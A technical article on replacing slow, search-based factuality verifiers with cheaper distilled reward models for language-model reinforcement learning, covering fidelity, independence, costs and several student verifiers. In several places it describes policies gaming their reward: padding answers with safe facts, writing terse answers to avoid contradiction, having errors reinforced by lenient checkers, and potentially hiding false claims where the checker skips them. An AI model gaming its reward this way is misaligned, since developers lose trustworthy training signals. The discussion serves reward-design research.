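# Distilling slow, tool-using verifiers into cheap learned reward models

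## What a tool-using verifier does and why its independence matters

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a large language model after its initial training. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, the score can rest on something outside the model, such as a web page that confirms a date, a test suite that a program passes, or a simulation of a bridge under load. A *tool verifier* is a checker that consults such a source before it gives a verdict. Tool verifiers are usually too slow and expensive to run on every answer, so developers run one on a sample, train a cheaper model to predict its verdicts, and use that model to score answers during training. The cheaper model may miss the very mistakes that the outside check was meant to catch.

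### The training loop

The model being trained, called the *policy*, samples a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines a search-based verifier with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's own. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Because only differences within the group matter, training does not discourage a false date that appears in every answer if the scorer accepts it every time.

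### From a biography to a number

A user might ask for a biography of the fighter Glover Teixeira, and the policy might reply that he is a Brazilian-born mixed martial artist who won the UFC light heavyweight title and became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023. The citizenship date is a real error, which *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found in a biography that the search-based assistant PerplexityAI wrote when the date was still in the future.

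A search-based verifier first has a language model split the reply into short claims that make sense on their own. This reply contains four: Teixeira was born in Brazil, he is a mixed martial artist, he won the title, and he became an American citizen on that date. Software then sends each claim to a search engine and collects the top results. A language model reads each claim beside its results and labels it supported or unsupported. The first three claims are labeled supported, but the fourth is labeled unsupported because Wikipedia gives November 2020. *Precision* is the fraction of claims that are supported, so this answer scores 3/4, or 0.75.

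Min and colleagues set out this scheme in May 2023, testing it on biographies with Wikipedia as the only source. They split text into claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, which searches Google. Song, Kim and Iyyer followed in June 2024 with *VERISCORE*, which ignores opinions, advice, fiction and anything else that no source could settle. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls checking claims one by one the dominant framework for verifying long answers, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on a VeriScore reward as a baseline.

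A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with their search results, the annotators found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines them with the inconclusive cases as "unsupported". A reward built on that label penalizes a true but obscure statement as heavily as an invented one. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses three verdicts instead, and instructs its judge never to count a claim as refuted because the evidence doesn't mention it.

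Precision alone also makes a poor reward, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. Chen and colleagues therefore used a sum of three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. The second term rewards detail, and the third helps keep the answer relevant. The third term was added after an early policy, asked who Leon Wildes was, identified him as an immigration attorney and then padded the reply with correct facts about immigration law.

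If the output is a program, the verifier runs it against tests and uses the results instead of searching and reading. If the output is a physical design or a robot's plan, a simulator computes what would happen and a fixed rule turns the outcome into a score.

### Distillation

*Knowledge distillation*, which Hinton and colleagues popularised in 2015, trains a fast "student" to predict the outputs of a slower "teacher", in this case the tool-using verifier. Developers run the verifier on a sample of answers and train the student on the pairs of answer and verdict. In *VERIFASTSCORE* (2025), Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues ran the VeriScore pipeline on about 9,000 answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list the claims and their labels in one pass. The method also works for teachers that are merely expensive. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge of web-browsing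 agents on 12,500 task attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled.

Distilling a tool verifier risks losing more than distilling an ordinary expensive judge, because the tool verifier's verdicts depend on information it looked up. Its verdict on Teixeira's citizenship, for example, relied on a date from Wikipedia. Rajendhran and colleagues' student still receives search results, so it may find that date again. A student that sees only the claim must recall the date from its own weights. If it can't, it has to guess from how plausible the claim sounds, and the policy wrote the claim because it sounded plausible.

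### Fidelity and independence

Two properties of the distilled model matter here, and high marks on the first can hide a failure on the second.

*Fidelity* is how closely the student's verdicts match the teacher's on a stated set of outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguished it from generalization, the student's accuracy on new data, and found that image classifiers often failed to match their teachers even when they had the capacity to do so. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in language models, agreeing with the teacher was only weakly linked to performing well. Low fidelity is not a great problem for someone who just wants a good small model, but it is for someone replacing a verifier, because they need the student to reproduce the verifier's verdicts. The scores that Rajendhran and colleagues' student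 gave to whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The match was looser on individual claims, where the student gave the same label to 66%, gave a different label to 17.6%, and left out 15%.

A checker is *independent* of the policy to the extent that its errors are not concentrated on the cases the policy gets wrong. Fidelity, by contrast, is how closely the student matches its teacher. The invented example below shows how much a student's fidelity and independence can differ. It covers 1,000 claims by a policy, 120 of them false, and assumes for simplicity that the tool verifier judges every claim correctly. A "slip" is a false claim that the policy makes in one sample and drops in the next. A "stable error" is one that it repeats in nearly every sample, which is roughly what people mean when they say that a model believes something.

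| Claims by the policy | Number | Checker A gets wrong | Checker B gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 880 | 8 | 88 |
| False, a slip | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| False, a stable error | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both checkers have the same fidelity, agreeing with the tool on 90% of claims. That is only slightly better than a checker that approved everything, which would agree 88% of the time. Checker A passes 90 of the 100 stable errors. Checker B wrongly rejects 88 true claims, but it errs at the same rate in all three groups, so it doesn't specially reward the policy for repeating its own mistakes.

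A checker that misses a stable error leaves it uncorrected and can also cause training to reinforce it. Suppose two answers to the same question contain the same nine true claims, but the first also contains a stable error. Under the first term of Chen and colleagues' reward, a verifier that catches the error gives the first answer 9/11, or 0.82, and the second 9/10, or 0.90, so training favors the answer without the error. A checker that misses the error gives the first answer 10/11, or 0.91, and the second still gets 0.90. Training then favors the answer with the error, and the detail term widens the gap. A developer who looks only at the reward would see it rise as training reinforces the error.

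Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. When one model graded another, it inflated the scores of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Specialization may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, purpose-built judge, though ambiguous rubrics and disagreement among the human raters may explain part of that overlap.

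The overlap is worse when a model checks itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small vision-language models on medical images and found that they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, its odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own as when it was another model's. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again helped little, because 79% of the time it made the same mistake or a compatible one. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, where a policy's internal scores measure how reliable or familiar a behavior looks to the policy rather than whether the task succeeded.

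Min and colleagues' results give some idea of how much an outside source helps a verifier. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. ChatGPT, judging the same biographies, estimated 90.1% from memory and 65.1% when given Wikipedia passages. From memory, it also rated its own biographies above PerplexityAI's, which were actually better, but with retrieval it ranked the two correctly. These results fit a simple explanation, that related models share gaps in their knowledge and a document fills some of them. They are not clean evidence of self-preference, since ChatGPT overrated the biographies of InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, by even more. Both OpenAI models date from November 2022, and newer ones know more. But a policy's stable errors are, by definition, about things it doesn't know, and a checker with similar training is likely to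 lack much of the same knowledge.

### What an outside source does not guarantee

A search-based verifier is only partly independent. The documents come from outside, but a language model still extracts the claims and reads the evidence, and it can make mistakes in both steps.

The same answer can get different scores depending on how its claims are extracted. If the extractor splits the last claim about Teixeira into two, that he became an American citizen and that he did so on November 25th, 2023, the first passes and precision rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. An extractor can also drop the context needed to check a claim, or miss the claim entirely, so that it never gets checked.

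Search snippets work well for checking encyclopedic facts but badly for checking claims that connect several things, such as one in Song and colleagues' sample about Japanese people encountering stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Poor search results can even make a judge worse. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a reward system that checks facts using either Google or the language model's memory. With GPT-4o mini, the Google version scored slightly lower overall (70.3 against 72.5), and they suspect noise in the search results was the reason. However, the benchmarks measure general accuracy, and a judge that works from memory can score well on them while sharing every consistent error of the policy it is meant to check.

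A verifier can lose its independence at the reading step without anyone noticing. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that depends on its evidence should then answer that it lacks enough information. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead kept 56% of its original accuracy. Some of that may be legitimate, since other useful sentences can survive the first deletion, but the model still kept about a third after four rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims and evidence raised accuracy on the FEVER fact-checking benchmark to 96%, but it also made the model depend far less on the evidence, and 89% of that accuracy survived the deletions. The training data contained no claims for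 which "not enough information" was the right answer, so nothing discouraged the model from learning to label claims without the documents. When Deng and colleagues added copies of the examples with the evidence removed and abstention as the target, the model depended on the evidence again and accuracy stayed at about 96%. Distilling a verifier by training only for agreement with it carries the same risk.

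A model may also keep a wrong verdict after it is given correct evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models about claims without any documents and picked out those on which a model gave the same wrong verdict every time. When they then supplied accurate evidence, the models corrected only 25% to 44% of these errors. Most models did better on errors where their first answers had varied. DeepSeek-V3, for example, corrected 67% of those errors and 41% of its consistent ones. The seven include several small or older systems, and within the Llama 3 family the 70-billion-parameter version corrected itself much more often than the smaller ones, so a current frontier model would probably do better. Even so, if the model that reads the evidence shares a stable error with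 the policy, the search can return the right page and the verdict can still be wrong. Using a reader from a different model family lowers that risk, though by Kim and colleagues' figures it does not remove it.

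## Working out whether a cheaper substitute is needed

Developers have to pay for labels, training and testing before a distilled model saves any money. Distilling is worthwhile only if the training run will score enough outputs to recover that cost and the tool verifier is still slow after a serious attempt to speed it up.

### What the published figures measure

VeriScore is slow mainly because it makes many model calls and searches one after another. Rajendhran and colleagues counted them for a typical answer of 14 sentences. VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract claims, one per sentence, then runs a Google search and a verification call for each of the roughly 23 claims it finds. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. At that pace, scoring the 512 answers sampled in a training step one at a time would take about 14 hours.

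Two other teams have calculated the cost of the rewards in their own training runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compared a search-based FActScore reward with their own system, KLCF, whose reward models don't look anything up during training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

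| Comparison | Tool verifier | Cheaper model | Ratio | Does the ratio include labeling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues, seconds per answer | 104.4 | 23.0 | 4.5 (reported as 6.6) | No |
| Li and colleagues, seconds of reward computation per step | 1,056 | 127 | 8.3 (reported as 5.4) | No, but they give 20 hours of preparation separately |
| Prasad and colleagues, dollars over the first 300 steps | 344,064 | 3,818 | 90 | No |

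In the first row, the average search time fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds and the average model time from 83.0 to 9.5. The total fell from 104.4 to 23.0 seconds, a ratio of 4.5. The reported 6.6 may be an average of the speedups on individual answers, which can differ from the ratio of the averages. The ratio of the averages is the right one for budgeting, because total time is the average multiplied by the number of answers. Searching now takes 59% of the student's time, so even if the model took no time, the ratio would rise only to 7.7. The speedup also doesn't count labeling about 9,000 training answers or training for one to two days on four A100 GPUs.

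Li and colleagues report a 5.4-fold speedup in reward computation, but that figure matches the speedup for a whole training step, which fell from 1,141 to 212 seconds. Generating answers and updating the policy take 85 seconds of each step under either reward, so the whole step speeds up less than reward computation does. Their 20 hours of preparation cover sampling answers, labeling the claims in them and training the reward models.

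Prasad and colleagues' gap is so wide partly because they left out the cost of the labels. The $344,064 covers only search fees for 32,768 samples per step over 300 steps, at $35 per thousand requests. It excludes Gemini's token charges and any time spent waiting, so it understates the bill. The $3,818 covers only the rent on 128 GPUs for the 12.4 hours they spent computing rewards. The labels also came from Gemini with search, which checked about 5 million names, dates and other claims in batches of ten, twice over, and then graded about 659,000 attempts to correct or retract the false ones. At the same price per request, those labels would have cost about $58,000, which cuts the saving on a first run from 90-fold to less than sixfold. About $35,000 of that is for finding the false claims, which a search-based pipeline would also need to do. Excluding that amount, the saving is about 13-fold.

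The price per search matters as much as the number of searches. Rajendhran and colleagues used a service that sells Google results at $0.75 per thousand queries. At that rate, one query for each of the 9.8 million samples would cost about $7,400, and the developer would also have to pay for a model to read the results.

### The break-even point

Let c_T be the cost of one verdict from the tool verifier and c_S the cost of one from the student. Let n be the number of labels, F the fixed cost of training and testing the student, and N the number of outputs the run will score. Developers who distill should also keep auditing by running the tool verifier on a random share a of the outputs the student has already scored.

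Using the tool verifier throughout costs N·c_T. Distilling costs n·c_T for labels, F for training, N·c_S for scoring and a·N·c_T for audits. Distilling is therefore cheaper once

N > (n·c_T + F) / ((1 − a)·c_T − c_S)

The costs can be in seconds, GPU-hours or dollars, as long as they all use the same unit. The denominator is always smaller than c_T, so N has to exceed n. With 9,000 labels, for example, distilling can't break even until the model has scored more than 9,000 outputs. If the denominator is zero or negative, distilling never breaks even.

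KLCF takes 20 hours, or 72,000 seconds, to prepare, and then saves 1,056 − 127 = 929 seconds per step. Without audits, the time saved equals the preparation time after 72,000/929, or about 78 steps, by which time the run has scored about 40,000 answers. Auditing 5% of answers would raise the number of steps to 83. Li and colleagues point out that a 100-step run saves 25.8 hours, but 20 of those hours only offset the preparation. Their settings imply a run of about 413 steps, which would save roughly 87 hours after subtracting the preparation time.

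The break-even point depends on whether it is calculated in hours or GPU-hours. Preparation used four H100 GPUs, for a total of 80 GPU-hours, and training used 16. If all 16 training GPUs sit idle while waiting for rewards, the substitute saves about 4.1 GPU-hours per step and the break-even point falls to 20 steps. Hours are the better measure for a developer with a deadline, and GPU-hours for one with a fixed GPU budget.

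For Prasad and colleagues, the same calculation with the $58,000 cost of labels in the numerator gives about 1.7 million samples, or 51 steps of a 360-step run. Rajendhran and colleagues' model has to handle about 13,000 answers to save as much time as its labeling and training took, if both systems handle answers one at a time.

Two assumptions in the formula favor distilling. The first is that F is a one-off cost. Li and colleagues collected separate labels and trained a separate truthfulness model for each of the three model sizes they tested, although they call their reward models permanently reusable, even across model sizes. If a student needs new labels as the policy changes, part of F recurs each time. The second assumption is that both rewards need the same number of samples to produce an equally good policy. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn from fewer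 samples if Gemini graded them directly, but their estimate doesn't account for this.

### Speeding up the tool verifier first

c_T in the formula should be measured with the tool verifier running efficiently. Li and colleagues timed VeriScore on 50 answers using two H100s. Handling requests one at a time took 234.5 seconds per answer, and allowing 100 at once cut that to 10.9, a 21-fold speedup without any distillation. Switching to KLCF's reward then gave a further 5.4-fold speedup.

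Chen and colleagues used the same idea to make a search-based reward fast enough for online training, which scores answers the policy has just written. Their version of VeriScore extracts claims from every sentence of an answer in one batch, runs all the Google searches concurrently, and verifies all the claims in another batch. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B do the extraction and verification on 32 H100s. The time per answer fell from about two minutes to under five seconds.

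The resulting policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, raised average precision on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 68.1%. It also made 23% more supported claims per answer, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. An offline method that learned from a fixed set of better and worse answers reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Online training with precision as the only reward gave a preference rate of 43.5%, and the rest of the improvement came from adding the relevance term. The best model was trained without the detail term. Chen and colleagues had no human check on these results, and they evaluated the policy with the original VeriScore, so some of the gain in precision could reflect habits that happen to score well on VeriScore.

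Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation or the cost of the searches. Verification occupied 32 of the 72 GPUs in Chen and colleagues' setup. In Li and colleagues' timings, VeriScore processed about 334,000 input tokens per answer whether or not it ran in parallel, compared with about 1,450 for KLCF. This may not matter to a developer with spare GPUs, but other developers need a verifier that processes less text.

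### One verdict from cached documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built such a verifier, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). Before training, they searched Google for each prompt, using a reference answer as the query. They saved up to ten web pages per prompt and dropped any prompt with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. The answer scores 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise.

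This design avoids live searches and claim extraction. The verifier reads about 4,000 tokens of evidence once per answer, whereas the VeriScore reward in the same experiments read about 1,000 tokens for every claim. Binary RAR processed answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore on eight H100s. Both rewards used the saved pages, so this speedup does not include any time saved by caching.

The reward that needed less computation also produced a better policy. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The hallucination rate is the percentage of false claims in long answers, or of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how helpful answers are. The last column averages the AlpacaEval score with scores from nine other tests of general ability.

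| Reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On biographies, the policy went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it dropped were mostly false. On short questions, it learned to answer "I don't know", which earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

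Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the result to the all-or-nothing score, which gives no partial credit for padding an answer with safe statements. Their ablations suggest that judging the answer as a whole also matters, since turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no score at a threshold of 0.5 still made answers less useful. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, though, because the VeriScore reward they used appears to have had no relevance term, whereas Chen and colleagues kept answers useful with a continuous score that included one.

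A policy can exploit binary RAR by writing very short answers, which contain little to contradict. Training penalizes drift from the original model, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty too low, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers. The score is also coarse, since a page of accurate history with one wrong date gets the same 0 as a page of made-up claims. If every answer in a group scores 0, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

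The saved pages also limit which errors the verifier can catch. In the earlier example, the answer with the false date earns a 0 if the pages on Glover Teixeira include the date he became an American citizen, but it earns a 1 if they cover only his fights, because nothing contradicts it. Because the pages come from searching for a reference answer, they are most likely to miss topics that the policy brings up and the reference answer does not. The verifier still checks claims about the topics the pages cover against an outside source.

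### When distilling is unnecessary

The clearest case for doing without a substitute is a short run. Chen and colleagues trained on about 3,900 prompts with four answers each, so their verifier scored roughly 16,000 answers. At $0.75 per thousand queries, the searches would have cost a few hundred dollars. A student that needed 9,000 labels would barely have paid for itself. The first 300 steps of Prasad and colleagues' run needed 9.8 million verdicts, about 600 times as many, and the labels paid for themselves within about 51 steps. Pilot experiments are usually closer in size to the first case, so it makes sense to start with the tool verifier and save its verdicts, which can serve as labels if a longer run follows.

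Distilling is also unnecessary when developers know the prompts in advance and a few documents cover most of what a good answer would say. Developers can cache those documents instead of searching live, and if one verdict per answer is enough, a single model call can judge each answer against them. This works well for biographies and encyclopedic questions, but not for research tasks in which the policy chooses its own direction, because developers can't predict which pages to save.

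Some tool verifiers are already fast enough. In Li and colleagues' runs, each step took 85 seconds, excluding the reward computation, so a verifier that scored all 512 answers in ten seconds would lengthen the step by only 12%. A short test suite running on many processors can be that quick. Replacing it with a learned model would save almost no time and add a new source of errors.

Finally, distilling makes no sense if the developers would distrust the student enough to audit most of its verdicts. Going by Rajendhran and colleagues' average times, the student takes 22% as long as the tool verifier, so auditing 78% of answers with the tool verifier would use up the entire saving, even before counting the labels needed to train the student.

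## Distilled models that still read the evidence

A developer who distills a tool verifier must choose how much of it to replace. The cautious option is to keep the search and replace only the model calls that extract claims, read the search results and judge the claims. A student that still receives search results is an *evidence-reading model*. VeriFastScore, which Rajendhran and colleagues distilled from VeriScore, is a well-documented example.

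### How VeriFastScore works

VeriScore extracts the claims first and uses each one as a search query. VeriFastScore searches before extracting claims. Software sends each sentence of the answer to Google unchanged, takes the top ten results for each, and joins the snippets into one text of about 4,000 tokens. The student then reads the answer and the snippets together and outputs a list of labeled claims. A formula turns the list into a score that combines precision with credit for making at least a typical number of claims.

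A sentence can make a poor search query. "He became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023" doesn't name Glover Teixeira, so Google may return nothing about him. The design pools the results for all the sentences and relies on the others to find what this one misses. A sentence that does name him will probably bring up his biography.

Rajendhran and colleagues got roughly 160,000 labeled claims from about 9,000 training answers. Just under half the answers came from data that VeriScore's developers had collected for human evaluation. GPT-4o and four small open models wrote the rest in response to prompts that GPT-4o-mini had selected as likely to draw factual replies.

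VeriScore judged each claim using search results for that claim, but in use the student gets search results for sentences. Only 17% of the pages from VeriScore's searches also appear in the sentence searches, and about 40% of claims have no page in common, although different pages may state the same facts. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore trained the student in two stages, first on the evidence VeriScore had used, then on a mix of 60% that kind of evidence and 40% results from sentence searches. In tests using sentence searches, the share of claims that the student found and labeled as VeriScore did rose from 51% after the first stage to 66% after the second.

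The second stage may also have taught the student to rely on its memory. If VeriScore found a page supporting a claim but the student's pool contains no such page, the training label is still "supported". The student can learn to predict that label only by recalling the fact or by judging how plausible the claim sounds. Some labels would be hard to predict from any evidence. In Rajendhran and colleagues' Magna Carta example, the claim that the charter's legacy inspires efforts towards justice worldwide is marked supported, but the same claim about freedom is marked unsupported. VeriScore searched for each claim separately, whereas the student reads one pool for both, so its input doesn't show why the labels differ.

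### How closely it matches VeriScore

Given the same kind of evidence and three worked examples, GPT-4o produced scores that correlated at only 0.33 with VeriScore's, against 0.80 for the student. Most of that gap seems to come from GPT-4o failing to list claims rather than misjudging them. It left out 71% of VeriScore's claims, and for about 29% of answers it listed none. On the claims it did list, it gave VeriScore's label about 70% of the time, against 79% for the student and 59% for a checker that marks everything supported. Those may have been the easier claims, however. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a current one would probably follow the format better.

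When Rajendhran and colleagues averaged each of 12 language models' scores over 100 prompts, the correlation rose to 0.94, because averaging cancels many of the errors on single answers. That helps with ranking models but not with reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from differences between its own answers to one prompt. Those answers resemble each other more than the test answers, which came from several models and a wide range of prompts. If VeriScore's scores varied half as much within a group of answers to one prompt as across the test set, and the student's errors stayed the same size, the correlation of 0.80 would drop to about 0.55. Errors that raise or lower every answer in a group equally would cancel, so the true figure could be higher. A developer can measure it by running both systems on a few hundred groups of the policy's answers.

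The first author also checked 401 of the student's claims, taken from 21 answers, against the evidence the student had read. Every claim came from the answer itself, but 8.5% of the labels (about 34) were wrong. In 76% of these errors, the student had marked an unsupported claim as supported, typically because a snippet matched only part of the claim or described a similar person or event at another time or place. If 41% of the sample was unsupported, as in the test set, the student accepted about 16% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 3% of the supported ones, so a reward with the same error rates would miss unsupported claims more often than it penalized supported ones.

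The student also missed claims in 29% of the 21 answers, and in half of those it listed claims only from the last few sentences. That is about three answers, so the rate of this second error is very uncertain. The error is still worrying in a reward model, because a policy would lose no reward by putting its false statements near the beginning.

### The scoring head

A reward is just a number, and writing out 20 claims to produce it is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore tried replacing the written list with a *scoring head*, a small added layer that converts the model's internal activations into a score. The model still took the answer and the pooled snippets as input.

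The VeriFastScore paper tested two designs for a head that predicts the score. One used the activations at the last token of the input, and the other used a learned weighted combination of the activations at every token. The experiments included starting from the plain Llama model and from the finished VeriFastScore, freezing the language model, and training it to write the claim list while the head predicted the score. The best version reached 75% accuracy on the training answers, 55% on the validation answers and 45% on the test answers. Its scores correlated poorly with VeriScore's, and the idea was abandoned.

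The drop from 75% to 45% is a sign of overfitting. But 75% is low for answers the model had trained on, so it also had trouble learning the task. Rajendhran and colleagues don't define how close a score had to be to count as accurate, so it's hard to tell how far 45% is from chance.

One explanation is that the model needs to write the claims down. To produce the score directly, it has to find about 20 claims, check each against 4,000 tokens of snippets, count the results and combine the counts, without writing any intermediate text. Another is that the scoring head had much less to learn from. The written list gives about 20 labels per answer, while a score is a single number that doesn't show which claim was wrong. Also, only 4,860 of the training answers had evidence from sentence searches. Training on the list and the score together should have eased the shortage of labels, but the method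 still didn't work, which somewhat favors the first explanation. Without separate results for each variant, the experiment can't show which explanation is right, and Rajendhran and colleagues leave other designs and training settings to future work.

Models can judge evidence without writing anything when the task is smaller. FactCG and MiniCheck-FT5, classifiers with 0.4 and 0.8 billion parameters, read a claim and a document and output only a score. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) lists their balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets, as 75.6% and 75.0%, close to GPT-4o's 75.9%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, so a checker that approves everything scores 50%.

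The scoring head's failure is therefore a reason to doubt that a model can score a whole answer in one step, at least after training on a few thousand answers, but only a weak reason to avoid extracting the claims first and scoring each with a small classifier. Ye and colleagues object that such classifiers need a different cutoff for each dataset, and with a fixed cutoff both fell to about 67% on a second benchmark. This matters less in training because a reward can use the raw score, although scores for different kinds of document may not be comparable.

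### Students that check one claim or one list

Ye and colleagues' own student has only 0.6 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning. Its teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, follows a routine borrowed from reading-comprehension tests. It checks that the document mentions the things the claim is about, then what the document states about them and their relation, and finally tries to infer whatever is left. One student model learns to split sentences into facts and another learns to check the facts. The checker first imitates the teacher's reasoning. It then trains on cases it got wrong and the teacher got right, learning to prefer the teacher's reasoning to its own. Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact rose from 56.3% to 71.3% after imitation and 73.6% after the second step, compared with 76.3% for the teacher.

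Much of that gain depended on training the student on data like the test data. When Ye and colleagues left LLM-AggreFact's examples out of the imitation stage, the student scored 62.1% on that benchmark instead of 71.3%. A policy's answers will also differ from the training data unless the developer includes some of them among the labeled examples.

The teacher was also more accurate when extraction and checking were separate. Its balanced accuracy was 76.3% on LLM-AggreFact and 78.0% on the second benchmark, compared with 74.4% and 72.3% when one prompt handled both jobs. VeriFastScore does both jobs in one pass, so it may give up some accuracy for speed, though fine-tuning could make up part of the loss.

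Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, started from human labels instead of a teacher's. Their evaluator, FENCE, is a Llama3-8B model that reads a claim and a document, writes a short critique, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverified. The labels came from public datasets in which people compared claims with documents. Llama3-70B wrote the critiques, and the researchers kept only those where its verdict matched the human label. They used the same filter to add documents from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph.

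FENCE reached 74.7% on ten of LLM-AggreFact's datasets, up from 66.4% before training. Fine-tuning on the original datasets alone gave 71.8%, and Llama3-70B scored 72.6%. A student can beat the larger model that helps train it because human labels determine which of that model's outputs it learns from. However, this filter discarded about 23% of the examples. Some of these had bad labels, but in others the human labels were presumably right and Llama3-70B was wrong. Those examples could have taught the student to avoid the larger model's mistakes.

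Xie and colleagues then used FENCE to train a policy without online reinforcement learning. Llama3-8B wrote several biographies of each person, FENCE flagged the false claims, and Llama3-8B corrected or deleted them. The researchers then trained Llama3-8B to prefer the higher-scoring versions. The share of correct facts rose from 51.0% to 65.4%, and the number of correct facts per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4. The evaluator accounts for only part of this gain. An existing method that ranks biographies without revising them reached 58.5% with a Llama model that had not been trained as a judge, and 60.9% with FENCE and its search tools.

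In a different design, a model reads the documents before training starts. In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model search repeatedly for each question and turn the passages it finds into a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model called Search-Gen-V, sees the question, one paragraph of the answer and the checklist. It marks each item as supported, partially supported or not supported by the paragraph. Ma and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher over the large Qwen3 model after experts reviewed the cases where the two disagreed and sided with Gemini 281 times and with Qwen3 225 times.

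About 85% of the teacher's labels were "not supported", so a student could have matched most of them by always giving that answer. Ma and colleagues reduced that share to 49% in the training data and measured results with macro F1, which weights the three labels equally. Training raised the student's F1 from 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the large Qwen3 model. Gemini's labels were treated as correct, so these scores measure agreement with Gemini rather than accuracy.

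A checklist of required facts is better at catching omissions than false additions. An answer that says Teixeira became a citizen in 2023 loses credit only if the list includes the correct date, November 2020. Even then, an answer that gives both dates in different paragraphs could score full marks, because only one paragraph has to satisfy each item. Each list also took one to two hours to build, and Ma and colleagues had not yet trained a policy with the student.

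| Student | Parameters | Source of labels | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFastScore (Rajendhran and colleagues) | 8 billion | VeriScore | Whole answer and pooled snippets | 0.80 correlation with teacher |
| FENCE (Xie and colleagues) | 8 billion | People, filtered with Llama3-70B | One claim and documents | 74.7% balanced accuracy |
| Claim checker (Ye and colleagues) | 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion | One claim and a document | 73.6% balanced accuracy |
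| Search-Gen-V (Ma and colleagues) | 4 billion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One paragraph and a checklist | 0.70 macro F1 |

On the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues used, Ye and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter checker averages 73.1%, FENCE 74.7%, and the tiny score-only FactCG 75.0%. So a student doesn't need to be large to judge one claim against a supplied document.

### Errors in reading the right page

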